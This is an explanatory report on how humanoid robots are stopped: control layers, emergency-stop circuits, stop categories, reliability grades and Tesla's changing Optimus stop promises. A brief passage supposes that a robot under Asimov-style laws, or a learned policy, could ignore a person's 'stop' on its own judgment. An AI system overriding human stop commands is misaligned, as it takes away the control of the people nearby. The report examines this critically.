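# Stop and Override Mechanisms for Humanoid Robots, and What Promises to Stop Guarantee

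## What does it take to stop a humanoid robot?

A humanoid robot has roughly the layout of a human body: a trunk, two arms with hands or grippers, a head with sensors, and either two legs or a wheeled base. Companies sell these robots, or plan to, for places designed for people, such as factory lines, shops and eventually kitchens. The robots are heavy and strong and share space with people, so their makers regularly assure the public that a person will always be able to stop one. A stop commitment is a public statement of this kind by a maker, seller or official. Elon Musk, the chief executive of Tesla, made an unusually specific one in 2022. He said that the company's robot, Optimus, should halt when anyone says "stop", through a chip that nobody can update remotely.

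Stopping a typical factory robot is fairly simple. Bolts hold the arm to the floor, a fence often keeps people away, and brakes clamp its joints when the power goes off. Cutting the power therefore puts the arm in a safe state, meaning one it can stay in without endangering anyone. A two-legged robot, however, has to keep moving to stay upright, so if it loses power, it falls, along with whatever it is carrying. What "a person can stop it" means for a humanoid therefore depends on which part of the robot receives the stop signal and which parts keep running.

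### From the task down to the battery

The top level of a humanoid's control system chooses its movements. Increasingly, this is a learned policy, a neural network trained to turn camera images, instructions and joint readings into movements. Engineers call the common type a vision-language-action model. It learns its behaviour from examples and practice rather than from rules a programmer wrote for each situation. Musk told investors in October 2026 that Tesla needs 10,000 to 20,000 robots rehearsing tasks to produce its training data, as Stanciuc reported in *Musk says training Tesla's Optimus robots is like raising a toddler* (2026). The alternative is a remote operator, who steers or supervises the robot from a distance, often with a headset and hand controllers. Some robots use both, with a person taking over when the policy gets stuck. Either way, the output is a stream of targets,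 such as a position for the right hand or a forward walking speed.

Those targets go to the balance controller, the fast software loop that keeps a legged robot upright by adjusting its joints. It reads the tilt of the trunk and the angle of each joint, works out how far the body has strayed from where it should be, and corrects, typically hundreds of times a second. The loop never finishes. A humanoid that seems to be standing still is making small corrections the whole time, rather like a passenger standing on a bus. (A robot on a broad wheeled base mostly does without this layer, which makes it much easier to stop.)

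The motor drives sit below the software and feed current to the motors so that each joint produces the force the controller commands. RJ Scaringe, who runs the carmaker Rivian and chairs a company that makes factory robots, points out in KSL's *Elon Musk's robot army would be his most ambitious plan yet* that every independent movement of a joint needs its own motor, actuator, gearbox and drive. His complaint is about cost, and his own company's robot has no legs. But the number of drives also matters for stopping, because a humanoid has dozens of joints and a stop at this level has to reach every joint that could hurt someone.

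At the bottom is the battery, with a switch between it and everything else.

A stop can enter at any of these levels. Suppose that the robot is walking across a kitchen with a pan of hot water:

| Where the stop enters | What it does | What keeps running | What happens to the pan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy or remote operator | Ends the task and asks for standing still | Balance controller, drives, battery | The robot finishes its step and stands there holding the pan |
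| Balance controller | Switches to a fixed routine, such as halting or crouching | Drives, battery, sensors | The robot halts within a step or two; some water may slop out |
| Motor drives | Block the force at the joints | Battery and, usually, computers and cameras | The legs give way and the pan goes down with the robot, unless brakes or damping hold the joints |
| Battery | Disconnects the motors, and in some designs the computers too | Momentum and gravity | The same fall, possibly with no record of it |

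The table shows the central difficulty, which is that a walking robot's most reliable stops can make it fall. A stop that enters at the top is gentle, but it needs a great deal of software to be working, possibly including the software that has just gone wrong. A stop that enters at the bottom depends on very few parts, so it is easier to trust, but it takes away everything the robot was using to stay on its feet. A factory arm can have a single switch that is reliable and also leaves the arm safe, and much of the engineering in walking robots is an attempt to achieve the same combination. Machinery standards sort stops along similar lines, according to whether power is cut at once, cut after a controlled halt, or left on.

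### Five things that people call stopping

People say "you can stop it" about several mechanisms that have little in common. A kitchen scene can illustrate the differences. A robot is carrying a pan from the stove to the sink, a four-year-old has wandered into its path, and a parent is standing at the far counter.

The parent might reach for an emergency stop, which is usually a red button on the robot's body or on a handheld remote. A person triggers it to avert or reduce a danger, and the robot must then stay stopped until someone deliberately resets it. It must not start moving again because the child has moved or the software has restarted. An emergency stop is also a safety function, meaning that its failure would raise the risk of injury, so engineers build and rate it for reliability. But if the button cuts the power while the child is a metre in front of the robot, the pan of water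 may fall on the child even though the stop worked as designed.

A robot triggers a protective stop itself when a sensor or monitor detects danger, in this case a person closer than a set distance. It can stop before an adult notices the danger, which is a large advantage in a kitchen. On some robots, the stop releases automatically once the way is clear. But the stop depends on the sensors detecting the person, and if the robot is holding a wide pan in front of its chest, its cameras may not see a small child standing close to it.

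The ordinary pause is a button in a phone app, meant for convenience, such as making the robot wait while someone mops the floor. The command may have to travel over the home's wireless network and through the same software that is running the task, and the maker has no particular duty to show how often it fails. Yet in this kitchen a pause that works probably gives a better result than the red button, since the robot stands still and keeps the pan level. Owners will notice this and may well get into the habit of using the app, even though the pause might not work if the software hangs.

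The parent wants the robot to back away and put the pan down. That would be an override, which is any means by which a person replaces the robot's current action with another. Stopping is the simplest override, but it is not the best one here. A remote operator who was already watching could make the robot walk backwards and set the pan on the counter. The operator would need a working connection, a clear view and a few seconds, and a child walking towards hot water may reach it before then.

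The parent will most likely just shout "stop!". If the robot's microphones pick up the word, its software recognises it and the learned policy then produces a halt, the robot has obeyed a command. Obedience differs from the mechanisms above because the policy that needs stopping must also do the stopping. If the policy treats the shout as background noise, or as a remark to the child, nothing else in the robot will act on it. A maker could instead add a separate circuit that detects one word and triggers a stop at a lower layer whatever the policy is doing, so that the word works like an emergency-stop button. The parent can't tell the two designs apart as long as everything works. Musk's mention of a chip that nobody can update remotely makes sense only as a description of the separate circuit.

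### Who stands near the robots now

The kitchen scenario is still mostly hypothetical, but companies are already shipping humanoids by the thousands. Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) put shipments for the first half of 2026 at more than 22,000, nearly four times as many as a year earlier, and projected more than 50,000 for the whole year. 东方财富网's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026), a notice on a Chinese finance portal, gives the firm's third-quarter count as more than 16,000, which brings the total for the first three quarters to more than 38,000.

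These numbers are uncertain. Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026) reports that the research firm IDC put the total for the same first half at nearly 25,000. Counterpoint credits the market leader, the Chinese maker AgiBot, with about 9,700 robots, while IDC credits it with just over 8,600. The firms may differ partly because they define humanoids differently. Counterpoint's market survey includes wheeled machines with two arms, so 38,000 should not be read as the number of robots that would fall over if they lost power.

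Where humanoid robots are used matters more for stopping them than how many are shipped. Entertainment and performance, combined with research and the collection of training data, accounted for over 60 percent of the first-half shipments Counterpoint Research counted. In a laboratory or training centre, the people nearby are mostly staff who know the machine and where its stop button is, while at a show they are an audience and perhaps one operator. Counterpoint notes that one of AgiBot's small humanoids is popular in China's rental market for performances. The person holding the remote for a rented robot could easily be new to it.

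Service and guidance came next, with about 19 percent. These robots work near customers and passers-by in shops, transport hubs and unmanned pharmacies. An emergency stop that relies on a trained person is poorly suited to an unmanned shop, which is designed to run without one. Growth has also been fastest in this category, with robots that serve the public in parks, shops and other public places accounting for most of the third-quarter increase, as 东方财富网 relayed. A photograph in Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026) shows a situation fairly similar to the pan of hot water, with an AgiBot robot giving a tea ceremony demonstration at a theme park in Zhuhai.

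Manufacturing accounted for 13 percent and warehousing for 5 percent. Employers there can train workers, mark out the floor, and decide who may come near. Even so, the robots can arrive quickly. AgiBot needed about four months to set up its first factory workstation and one to two weeks for each copy, according to the Shanghai government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026).

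Those shares leave at most about 3 percent for everything else. Unless Counterpoint counts home robots under "service", they make up a very small part of the total so far.

Musk told Tesla shareholders in December that he expects at least one robot in every American home, KSL reported. On Tesla's October earnings call, he said that deliveries of Optimus to outside customers would begin around the end of 2027. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*, adds that the first jobs will be industrial ones that are dangerous, repetitive or run around the clock. Accounts of the December meeting differ on when Optimus will reach homes. 凤凰网's *特斯拉2026年股东大会* (2026) says this will happen gradually, as production grows, while Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026) reports that Musk put it roughly a year away, and notes that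 Tesla has neither opened orders nor announced a price. Until deliveries start, customers cannot test whether an Optimus in their home stops when told to.

### Promise, design, product, test, certificate

A maker can promise a stop, design it, build it, test it and have it certified. Each is a separate fact that needs its own evidence, but people tend to treat a confident promise as proof of all five.

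A recording or a press release is enough to establish what the maker promised. Checking the design takes the drawings, which show whether a spoken stop command goes to the learned policy or to a separate circuit. The robot in the shop may still lack a good design's stop mechanism, because the maker dropped a part to save money or sells the remote separately, and only someone who has that model can check. Test results also depend on the test conditions. A neat halt on a flat floor with empty hands is weak evidence of how the same robot will stop in mid-stride while carrying two litres of hot water.

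A certificate records that an outside body has compared the product with a written standard, so it can be no better than that standard. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies from 2021 to 2025 and found that most dealt with physical safety, fewer dealt with cybersecurity or standardization, and the adaptation of key safety standards lagged behind the technology. A certificate might correctly rate a robot's power cut as extremely reliable without addressing what the robot will land on if it falls when the power is cut.

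## What have robot makers promised about stopping?

Musk's remark about the word "stop" comes from an interview with Chris Anderson, the head of TED, at Tesla's Texas factory. TEDxTallinn's *A future worth getting excited about* gives the recording date as 6 April 2022. While discussing robots at home, Musk said that people would need to be careful to avoid a dystopia. He proposed a "localized ROM chip on the robot that cannot be updated over the air", according to the transcript in muskwords.pages.dev's *Elon Musk*. The manufacturer fixes the contents of ROM, or read-only memory, when it makes the chip, and an over-the-air update is one sent wirelessly. Musk said of the command "stop" that "if anyone said that, then the robot would stop".

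Musk hedged, saying he thought such a chip would be important, giving the spoken word as an example, and ending with "type of thing". Tesla had no prototype to show yet, so he was describing a feature that a future robot ought to have. Quartz reported that he was already implementing the feature, and described the halt as "quick commands that will instantly deactivate it". Deactivating a two-legged robot, rather than halting it, could make it fall.

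Musk had given a different kind of assurance eight months earlier, when he introduced the robot in August 2021. Quartz quotes him as saying it would be "slow enough so you can run from it, and most likely overpower it". This is a fallback for when every stop has failed, and it works even if the robot doesn't respond to commands. But it requires a person who can outrun or overpower the robot. The grandmother and the children in the TED conversation might not be able to do either, even at the walking speed that Musk and Anderson discussed.

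Some makers now advertise their robots' ability to fight rather than to stop. In October 2026 the Chinese company Unitree released a promotional video in which its new H2-X humanoid fights off an intruder, according to the newsletter The Rundown Robotics, cited in *Media Monitor* (2026). The H2-X is based on a robot that is 1.8 metres tall and weighs 70 kilograms. The video doesn't show whether an operator was controlling it.

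### From a word to a button to a phone

Musk returned to the subject on 30 September 2022 at AI Day, where Tesla presented its technology to possible recruits. The robot was very new, and Bloomberg's *Tesla Shows Latest Optimus Robot Prototype With Opposable Thumbs* (2022) quotes Musk saying that it could do more than the audience had seen, but "we just didn't want it to fall on its face".

An audience member asked whether Optimus would be able to hold a conversation, and what the end goal was. Musk said that talking to it would feel quite natural. He then brought up the Terminator films and said, according to *Tesla AI Day 2022 Transcription with Whisper*, posted by L0rdCha0s, "we are designing in safeguards where you can locally stop the robot". He again mentioned the read-only chip and called it essential, but the trigger was now a "localized stop button or remote control, something like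 that, that cannot be changed", and he no longer mentioned a spoken command.

This version is firmer than the one from April in two ways. Tesla "is designing" the safeguard, whereas in April Musk only thought it important, and "cannot be changed" rules out more than just remote updates. But it is weaker for bystanders, who could have stopped the robot by shouting under the April version and now have to find a button or the person with the remote.

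Asked at the same event how people would intervene when the robot did something wrong, a member of the Tesla team said that operators would be able to take over remotely, especially during training. He also hoped, but did not promise, that the team would design the robot so that a person could "just, like, hold it and it will stop" before it crushed a hand. This may be the most useful stop for someone already in contact with the robot.

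A year later the list had changed again. A Tesla video of Optimus stretching showed a red button on the back of its neck, which Tesla Oracle's *Tesla shares Optimus robot's AI progress* (2023) took to be the power switch. According to the same article, Musk wrote on X that people would have several ways to pause the robot or turn it off, including a remote control and the owner's phone. He added that the user's decision would be final and that Tesla would not override it. This new commitment is valuable because it addresses a conflict between the person in the room and the company that runs the servers. However, Tesla Oracle's account of the post doesn't mention the chip or the spoken word, and the promise of control is now mainly to the owner rather than to "anyone".

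By 2026 the public statements were mostly about dates. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January, Musk gave the end of 2027 as the date for public sales, as eWeek's *Elon Musk* reported. ClubAlfa's *From Cybercab to Optimus* reported his condition that Tesla first be fully confident in the robot's reliability, safety and range of functions, and called it a convenient escape hatch for the deadline. The condition is also a weak safety promise, since Tesla alone decides when it is confident. In October, Lambert reported that Musk cited hands, durability and AI as the remaining obstacles.

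Lambert (2026), in *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize*, put Optimus output at several hundred a week in September, and by October Tesla had begun making what it calls production-quality units in Fremont, California. Tesla must therefore have already either put a read-only stop chip on those robots' circuit boards or left it out. Neither Modern Robotics & A.I. nor 凤凰网 mentions a stop feature in its account of what Musk told shareholders about Optimus in December 2026, though both report the planned capacity of a million robots a year and the prediction that Optimus will eventually bring in 80 percent of Tesla's revenue. Musk may have said something about stopping that both outlets left out.

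### Five conditions

For a stop commitment to protect someone, five conditions have to hold when that person needs it:

1. The person can give the command.
2. The robot detects it.
3. The command has authority over whatever the robot is currently doing.
4. The body reaches a safe state.
5. Nobody has removed or disabled the function.

A stop works only if all five conditions hold, so it is less dependable than any one of them. As a hypothetical example, if each condition held 95 percent of the time and failed independently of the others, the stop would work only about 77 percent of the time (0.95⁵). A maker can therefore accurately describe one excellent component and still have an unreliable stop.

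The best part of Musk's 2022 sentence is that anyone can give the command, including the visiting neighbour and the four-year-old, who don't have the app. But a robot that stops for anyone will also stop for the intruder in Unitree's video. A maker can't sell a robot that both obeys everyone's stop command and guards against intruders unless it can tell people apart, which would bring back the risk of ignoring the child. Musk's choice seems right for a home robot, since children and guests are far more common than burglars. But a spoken command doesn't help someone who cannot speak, and Musk did not say whether it would work in other languages.

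He didn't say how the robot would detect the command. "Stop" is an awkward choice because people say it all day, to dogs, to each other and on television. A robot that halts every time will annoy its owner, and the maker will be tempted to make the detector stricter, which will make it miss real commands. He also left unclear what the chip would contain. If it holds the speech recogniser itself, Tesla can't improve the recogniser after the sale. If it holds only the halting routine, the recogniser sits in ordinary software, and a bad update could prevent the robot from recognising the command even though the chip still works.

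The words "then the robot would stop" imply that the command overrides any task, but they don't make clear whether it also overrides a remote operator. This matters in practice because a person standing next to a robot may not know whether software or a human is steering it. After an Optimus collapsed in late 2025, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Tesla promotes Optimus as its next big breakthrough*, reported doubts about how autonomous the robots really were. Musk's 2023 post comes closer to answering the question, at least for people with a remote, a phone or access to the switch. He did not say how long the halt would last or who could tell the robot to carry on. If another person can undo the halt a second later by saying "go on", it falls short of an emergency stop.

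The biggest gap is that Musk did not specify the safe state. "Stop" could mean standing still, crouching or collapsing. At AI Day, a Tesla engineer showed a simulation of Optimus falling over, made with the company's car-crash software. He said the aim was to limit damage to the robot, especially to the gearboxes in its arms, which are difficult and expensive to fix. He wanted the robot to be able to get up and continue working, but did not discuss what it might land on.

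The last condition is removal, which Musk talked about most. Read-only memory can protect the chip's contents from a remote rewrite, but it can't keep Tesla from leaving the chip out of a later model. In answer to a question about the hand at AI Day, Musk said the technical solutions on show were not "locked in stone", and he did not exempt the stop.

### Laws, loyalty and a puncture

Other assurances limit which orders a robot will follow. When someone at AI Day asked whether Tesla would open up its humanoid research to outsiders, Musk worried about misuse and said that owners could instruct Optimus only within "some laws of robotics that you cannot overcome", such as not harming others. The phrase "laws of robotics" comes from the science fiction of Isaac Asimov, whose robots must obey people unless obeying would let a human come to harm. Musk did not say which laws he had in mind. Under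 Asimov's, a robot carrying a hot pan could ignore "stop" if it judged, perhaps correctly, that halting would hurt someone. But a stop is there for cases in which the robot's judgement is wrong, so a maker that promises both a stop and such laws needs to say which takes priority.

In July 2026, a Chinese firm marketed lifelike humanoid robots as loyal. Digital Journal's *Chinese firm sells hyper-real, 'always loyal' humanoid robots* (2026) quotes the firm's pitch that the robot will "never betray you, will always be loyal to you". This is a poor safety claim, although buyers could easily mistake it for a good one. Loyalty to the buyer doesn't mean the robot will halt for the buyer's guest, and it might well finish the buyer's last order before stopping. Customers also can't test a promise this vague.

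Satyress, a California company, gives the most concrete account of stopping in this group, though some people online suspect that its product is an art project. The company is developing ThreeHalves, a rescue machine more than six feet tall, with a humanoid upper body on four legs, which is pictured with chainsaws. *Terrifying Rescue Robot Comes With Instructions To 'Kill It'* (Newsweek, 2026) describes the safety section of the company's website. Satyress says there that brakes and pin locks immobilise the machine if a system fails, and that anyone can stop it moving by piercing its shared air reservoirs. An ordinary American doorway slows it considerably, and it can't turn around in some narrow hallways. The company also offers larger horns to keep it from getting through pedestrian doors.

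Satyress has an easier problem than Tesla because a four-legged body can lock in place without toppling, and the company is not developing the machine to act autonomously. Getting close enough to puncture a reservoir could also be dangerous if the chainsaw is running. But the account names physical parts and describes what happens when they fail, which an inspector could check on the machine itself.

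Set against the five conditions, the promises compare as follows:

| Promise | Person can give the command | Robot detects it | Authority over the task | Safe state | Nobody can remove it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, August 2021: slow and weak | Anyone fit enough to flee or fight | Not needed | Not needed | Unsaid | A mechanical limit, according to Musk |
| Musk, April 2022: spoken "stop" | Anyone who can speak | Unsaid | Implied, without exceptions | Unsaid | No remote updates |
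| Musk, September 2022: button or remote | Whoever can reach one | Unsaid | Implied | Unsaid | "Cannot be changed" |
| Tesla team, September 2022: hold the robot | Anyone touching it | Unsaid | A hope | Partly: no crushed hand | Unsaid |
| Musk, September 2022: laws of robotics | Unsaid | Unsaid | Limits harmful orders; stopping unsaid | Unsaid | Users "cannot overcome" the laws |
| Musk, September 2023: remote, phone or switch | Mainly the owner | Unsaid | Final, even against Tesla | Unsaid | Unsaid |
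| Chinese firm, July 2026: "always loyal" | Unsaid | Unsaid | Vaguely implied, for the buyer | Unsaid | Unsaid |
| Satyress, July 2026: brakes, locks, reservoirs | Someone close by with a sharp tool | Not needed for a puncture | Not needed for a puncture | Brakes and pins hold the machine | No software update can undo a puncture |

The safe-state column is nearly empty for the two-legged robots, probably because the people asking about stopping were afraid that robots would turn against their owners. Musk brought up the chip once after joking about robots that murder people in their sleep and once after mentioning the Terminator. A chip that nobody can rewrite is a sensible safeguard against that danger, but it helps much less when a robot is working normally and holding a pan of hot water with a child in front of it.

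### A standard or a reassurance

There are good reasons to take these statements seriously. Musk made his publicly, twice in six months, and they were specific enough to check. Anyone with access to an Optimus can shout "stop" at it, and an engineer can look for the chip. Tesla has called the safeguard essential, so selling a robot without it would be awkward. Even a loose public promise gives journalists and customers something to ask about and rival makers something to match. Whether a court could use such a promise depends on the law.

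A counterargument is that the promise has already changed twice without visibly hurting Tesla. Yet it affected the public immediately. In 2022, before Tesla had shown a prototype, Teslarati's *Elon Musk on Optimus humanoid robot production and price* quoted the "stop" remark as a sign of the forethought already put into the design. Companies can also take money this early. According to *Media Monitor*, the New York startup Tuesday Labs is accepting refundable $200 deposits on a two-legged home robot that still needs a major hardware redesign. Buyers who rely on a promise about stopping at that point are relying on a machine whose design the maker has not settled.

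Musk did offer a way to hold Tesla to account when he told the AI Day audience that the public controls the company through its shares, and that "if I go crazy you can fire me". Shareholders re-elected him as a director in December 2026, but that vote covered the whole business, so it is weak evidence of their views on stop buttons. The people who most need a robot to stop are also often bystanders, who may own no shares. Musk himself seems to have seen the limits of self-policing, because he called for an AI regulator straight after describing the chip in the TED interview.

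Tesla's driverless car, the Cybercab, is a reason to ask, before buying a robot, what controls its owner will have. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that Musk told the December meeting Tesla would sell a few Cybercabs that month, although the software that lets owners recover a stuck car was unfinished and Tesla staff were still moving stuck cars remotely. Recovering a car is different from stopping a robot, but Tesla had remote control of the car before owners had the equivalent, which is an uncomfortable precedent for a promise that the user's decision will be final.

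On balance, the 2022 statement is more useful as a test of Optimus than as evidence about it. Anyone applying the test must first choose which promise to use, because Musk has at different times promised a stop by spoken word, by a button or remote control backed by a read-only chip, and by phone.

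## How does an emergency stop work, and how reliable is it?

The button is the stop engineers know best among those Musk has promised. Factories have used red emergency-stop buttons for decades, and international standards specify how they must behave and how often they may fail. The industrial emergency stop is therefore a natural benchmark for any claim that a person can always stop a humanoid.

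### One press of the red button

Suppose a worker sees a robot arm swinging towards a colleague inside the fence and hits the red button. The button has two pairs of electrical contacts behind it, called normally closed because they touch, and let current through, until someone presses it. Until then, a small current runs continuously to the button and back from a safety relay, a box that monitors the current and shuts the machine down when it disappears. Large installations use a safety controller, a programmable computer built for the same job. Pressing the button forces the contacts apart, the current stops, and the relay typically reacts within a few hundredths of a second.

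In a normally closed emergency stop circuit, current flows until someone presses the button, which opens the circuit and stops the machine. A cut cable, loose terminal or failed power supply also interrupts the current, so the machine stops. Some production is lost, but the fault is revealed. If pressing the button closed the circuit instead, a cut cable would disable the button, and nobody would know until they needed it. The same principle applies to the relays. The American standard NFPA 79 requires non-retentive relays for an immediate power cut, according to Control Design's *how machines stop in emergency situations*. These relays open when they lose power instead of staying in their last position.

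A crushed cable can still disable a single circuit. If two of its wires touch, current may bypass the button, and pressing it then does nothing. The button therefore has two pairs of contacts, each with its own circuit, or channel, and either channel can stop the machine alone. The relay also compares the channels, and if one opens while the other stays closed, it blocks a restart until someone repairs the fault. Many relays also send short test pulses down each channel to detect touching wires before anyone needs the button.

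The relay then removes the torque, or turning force, from the motors. A motor drive produces torque by rapidly switching current on and off, so blocking this switching removes the torque. The motor can still move afterward, and Schneider Electric warns users of its drives to keep everyone out of the area while the machine coasts to a halt. Brakes on a robot arm's joints hold it against gravity. They also follow the broken-wire principle, because springs push them shut and electricity holds them open.

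The emergency stop button stays down after the worker lets go. To get the arm moving again, someone has to twist it or pull it out and then give a separate start command.

### Cutting the power now, later or not at all

The standard for the electrical equipment of machines is IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2016), usually known by its number, IEC 60204-1. The IEC, the International Electrotechnical Commission, sorts stops in it into three categories according to what happens to the power. Drive makers offer a matching function for each category, and Pilz's *International standard EN / IEC 61800-5-2* pairs them up:

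| Stop category | Drive function | What the motors do | Power once the machine is still |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Safe torque off (STO) | Lose torque at once, then coast or brake mechanically | Off |
| 1 | Safe stop 1 (SS1) | Slow down under control, then lose torque | Off |
| 2 | Safe stop 2 (SS2) | Slow down under control, then hold their position | On |

Safe torque off is the simplest of these functions and the easiest to make reliable, because the drive only has to stop producing torque. SEW-Eurodrive's *Safety subfunctions* describes it as a separate input on the drive that an external safety relay or controller switches off. The software that plans the machine's movements is not involved.

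Safe stop 1 is gentler because the drive uses the motors as brakes. On ABB's IRC5, a factory robot controller, the motors brake for about one second before the power goes off, according to *Protective stop and emergency stop*. But this controlled slowdown may not be guaranteed. SEW-Eurodrive describes a timed version in which the relay waits for a set time and then cuts the torque. Schneider Electric states that the controlled slowdown in a category 1 stop on its own equipment "is not safety-relevant". If the slowdown fails, the machine may keep moving until the timer runs out, and the designer has to plan for that.

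After a safe stop 2, which is a category 2 stop, the drive keeps the motors powered and monitors whether they stay still. wenglor's *Stop Category* rules out category 2 for shutting down a machine when there is danger, and the international standard for emergency stops allows only categories 0 and 1. This restriction makes sense for a factory arm, since a person may have to reach in among motors that only electronics are holding still. It is a problem for a two-legged humanoid, which needs power to balance, because only category 2 leaves the power on after the stop.

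In practice, the labels don't always match the table. *Stop Categories*, from Universal Robots, which makes lightweight robot arms for work next to people, matches some of the company's category 2 stops to safe stop 1. Asking whether the motors still have power once the robot has stopped is more useful to a buyer than relying on the label.

Much of the published guidance also assumes that a machine without power is safe. *Safe drive controls with frequency inverters* (Werner, Zilligen and colleagues, 2019), a guide from the research institute of Germany's statutory accident insurers, makes this an explicit condition of its example circuits and deals separately with loads that gravity can pull down. A two-legged robot fails the condition whenever it is standing, because it can fall if it loses power, so its maker can't make it safe simply by copying a circuit from the guide.

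The current edition of IEC 60204-1 dates from 2016 and was amended in 2021. A seventh edition is in preparation, and IEC's project entry, *Safety of machinery*, lists 30 November 2026 as the date for a voting draft. A separate standard, IEC 61800-5-2, covers the drive functions. IEC last revised it in 2016.

### What the button is for

*Safety of machinery* (ISO 13850, 2015), a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), sets the rules for emergency stops. A single human action must be enough to trigger the stop, and the danger it addresses can be to people, the machine or the work in progress. ISO put the standard under periodic review in October 2025, but the 2015 edition remains in force.

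An emergency stop must be available at all times and override everything else the machine is doing, in every operating mode. For example, a remote operator could not keep driving a machine after someone had pressed its stop button. It is unclear whether Musk's spoken "stop" would also prevent this. The only limit on the override is that it must not interfere with other protective functions, such as releasing someone who is trapped. As on the factory arm, resetting the stop must not by itself start the machine.

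Two further requirements are much harder for a humanoid to meet. The stop must not create additional hazards, and the decision to press must not "require the consideration of the resultant effects". A frightened person should be able to hit the button without first working out what will happen. The parent in the kitchen has to choose between a red button that may make the robot drop the pan and an app that may not respond, which is a choice ISO wants designers to rule out.

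The standard gives designers some discretion. Equipment such as a magnetic chuck, which holds a metal workpiece by magnetism, may have to keep running after the stop, because without power it could release a heavy part that is still spinning. A robot gripping a pan of hot water poses much the same problem, so there is a precedent for a stop that keeps the fingers closed. An emergency stop may also do more than halt the machine, such as reversing a movement, which could free a hand caught between two rollers.

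ISO exempts machines for which an emergency stop wouldn't reduce the risk. Cutting a humanoid's power can make it fall, but that seems a better reason to redesign the stop than to claim this exemption, because the standard lets the designer choose a controlled halt and a set shutdown sequence.

ISO treats even a good emergency stop as a backup, a "complementary protective measure" that nobody may use as a substitute for guards and other safety functions. The factory example shows why. The worker had to be looking the right way, understand what was happening, reach the button and press it, all before the arm arrived. A fence protects the colleague even when nobody is looking. Werner and colleagues say designers should first make the machine inherently less dangerous, then add guards and complementary measures such as emergency stops, and finally put warnings in the manual for whatever risk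 remains.

In the kitchen, this might mean limiting the robot's speed and strength, and keeping it from carrying boiling water near small children. The next step would be sensors that stop the robot near a person, and a red stop button for cases the sensors miss. A maker who offers only the button has skipped the first step, which is to limit what the robot can do.

### How often may it fail?

Engineers grade a safety function by its performance level under the standard ISO 13849-1, whose current edition dates from 2023. According to IDEC, a maker of safety switches, the level depends on the average probability of a dangerous failure per hour. A dangerous failure leaves the function unable to do its job, as when a relay contact welds shut. A broken wire that halts the machine doesn't count as dangerous.

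The grades run from a, the lowest, to e. Schneider Electric's *Performance Level (PL)* lists them as hourly probabilities, and the last column here converts these into the average wait for a dangerous failure on a machine that runs day and night:

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time to one failure |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 to 11 years |
| b | 3 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | 11 to 38 years |
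| c | 1 in a million to 3 in a million | 38 to 114 years |
| d | 1 in ten million to 1 in a million | 114 to 1,140 years |
| e | 1 in 100 million to 1 in ten million | 1,140 to 11,400 years |

A level d stop will almost never fail in any one household, but some failures are likely across a large fleet. Suppose that the 38,000 or so humanoids shipped in the first three quarters of 2026 all had level d stops and ran for 2,000 hours a year each. That is 76 million hours, so between about 8 and 76 of the robots would lose their stop function each year. Far fewer people would get hurt, since an injury also requires someone to need the stop before anyone has found the fault. A level e stop is more reliable, but it still isn't guaranteed to work every time.

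To work out which level a machine needs, designers ask how badly it could injure someone, how often and how long people are exposed, and whether a person could still get out of the way. DGUV's *IFA Report 2/2017e* (2017), another guide from the German accident insurers, mentions that slow movement can make escape possible. This makes Musk's 2021 remark about outrunning the robot relevant to engineering, because a slow machine may need only a less reliable stop, at least among people who can dodge it.

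Reaching the level depends on good components, whether the circuit still works after a single fault, and how much of the circuit tests itself. In Wieland Electric's *Manual Functional Safety*, an example circuit that combines an emergency stop with a door switch on one channel reaches level c, while a two-channel circuit of emergency stops reaches d. A second channel helps much less against a fault that affects both channels. For example, if the contact block works loose from the back of the button, both pairs of contacts may stay closed however hard someone presses. DGUV also lists dirt, overheating and short circuits as shared causes. The standard requires designers to score at least 65 out of 100 points for countermeasures against such causes.

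The rating covers the chain from the button's contacts, through the relay, to the parts that remove the torque. It does not cover the person who has to press the button. A button on the back of a robot's neck can be rated level e and still be useless to a child or to anyone the robot is facing. A remote with the same rating can be useless because it is in a drawer.

The performance level also does not show that the machine's reaction is the right one. DGUV's *Fourth Edition of EN ISO 13849-1* explains that designers must specify what triggers each safety function, how the machine must react to reach the intended safe state, and which performance level the function requires. The performance level then applies to the specified reaction, even if that reaction is to make a humanoid go limp.

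Design mistakes are harder to quantify than worn-out parts. DGUV points out that software accounts for a large proportion of the faults built into a system from the start, and the standard deals with these mainly through rules for writing and testing the software. A calculation based on component failures doesn't include errors such as a speech recogniser mistaking "stop" for "shop", because no component has failed. The maker of a voice-operated stop would need separate evidence of how often it mishears people.

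Critics also dispute some of the numbers used in the calculation. IEEE's *Safety of Machinery* (2023), a presentation on the new edition of ISO 13849-1, objects that designers can now assign a component a performance level and a corresponding failure rate without any failure data. It also objects that one permitted way to show protection against electrical interference relies on a scoring method with no peer-reviewed publications or trial data behind it. The first objection is more worrying for humanoids, because many of their joints and drives are too new to have much of a track record. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2026), a new technical report, offers more precise ways to calculate failure rates for one- and two-channel systems, but these can't make up for missing data.

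### Turning time into distance

A stop can work perfectly and still come too late. Designers therefore calculate how far from the danger a sensor has to detect a person, using a formula whose familiar form is:

S = K × T + C

S is the separation distance, K is the speed at which a person approaches, and T is the total time from the moment the sensor reacts until the danger has ended. C is an allowance, for example for how far a hand can reach past a light beam before the sensor notices it. For a person who walks towards a machine at 1.6 metres per second, with a total stopping time of half a second, the calculation is:

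S = 1.6 × 0.5 + C = 0.8 metres + C

The current edition of ISO 13855, *Safety of machinery* (2024), splits the allowance in two. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards* gives the new formula as S = (K × T) + D_DS + Z, where D_DS covers the reach past the sensor and Z covers factors such as measurement error and brakes that weaken with age. For a hand or arm, K starts at 2 metres per second, but designers may use the walking speed if the resulting S is above half a metre.

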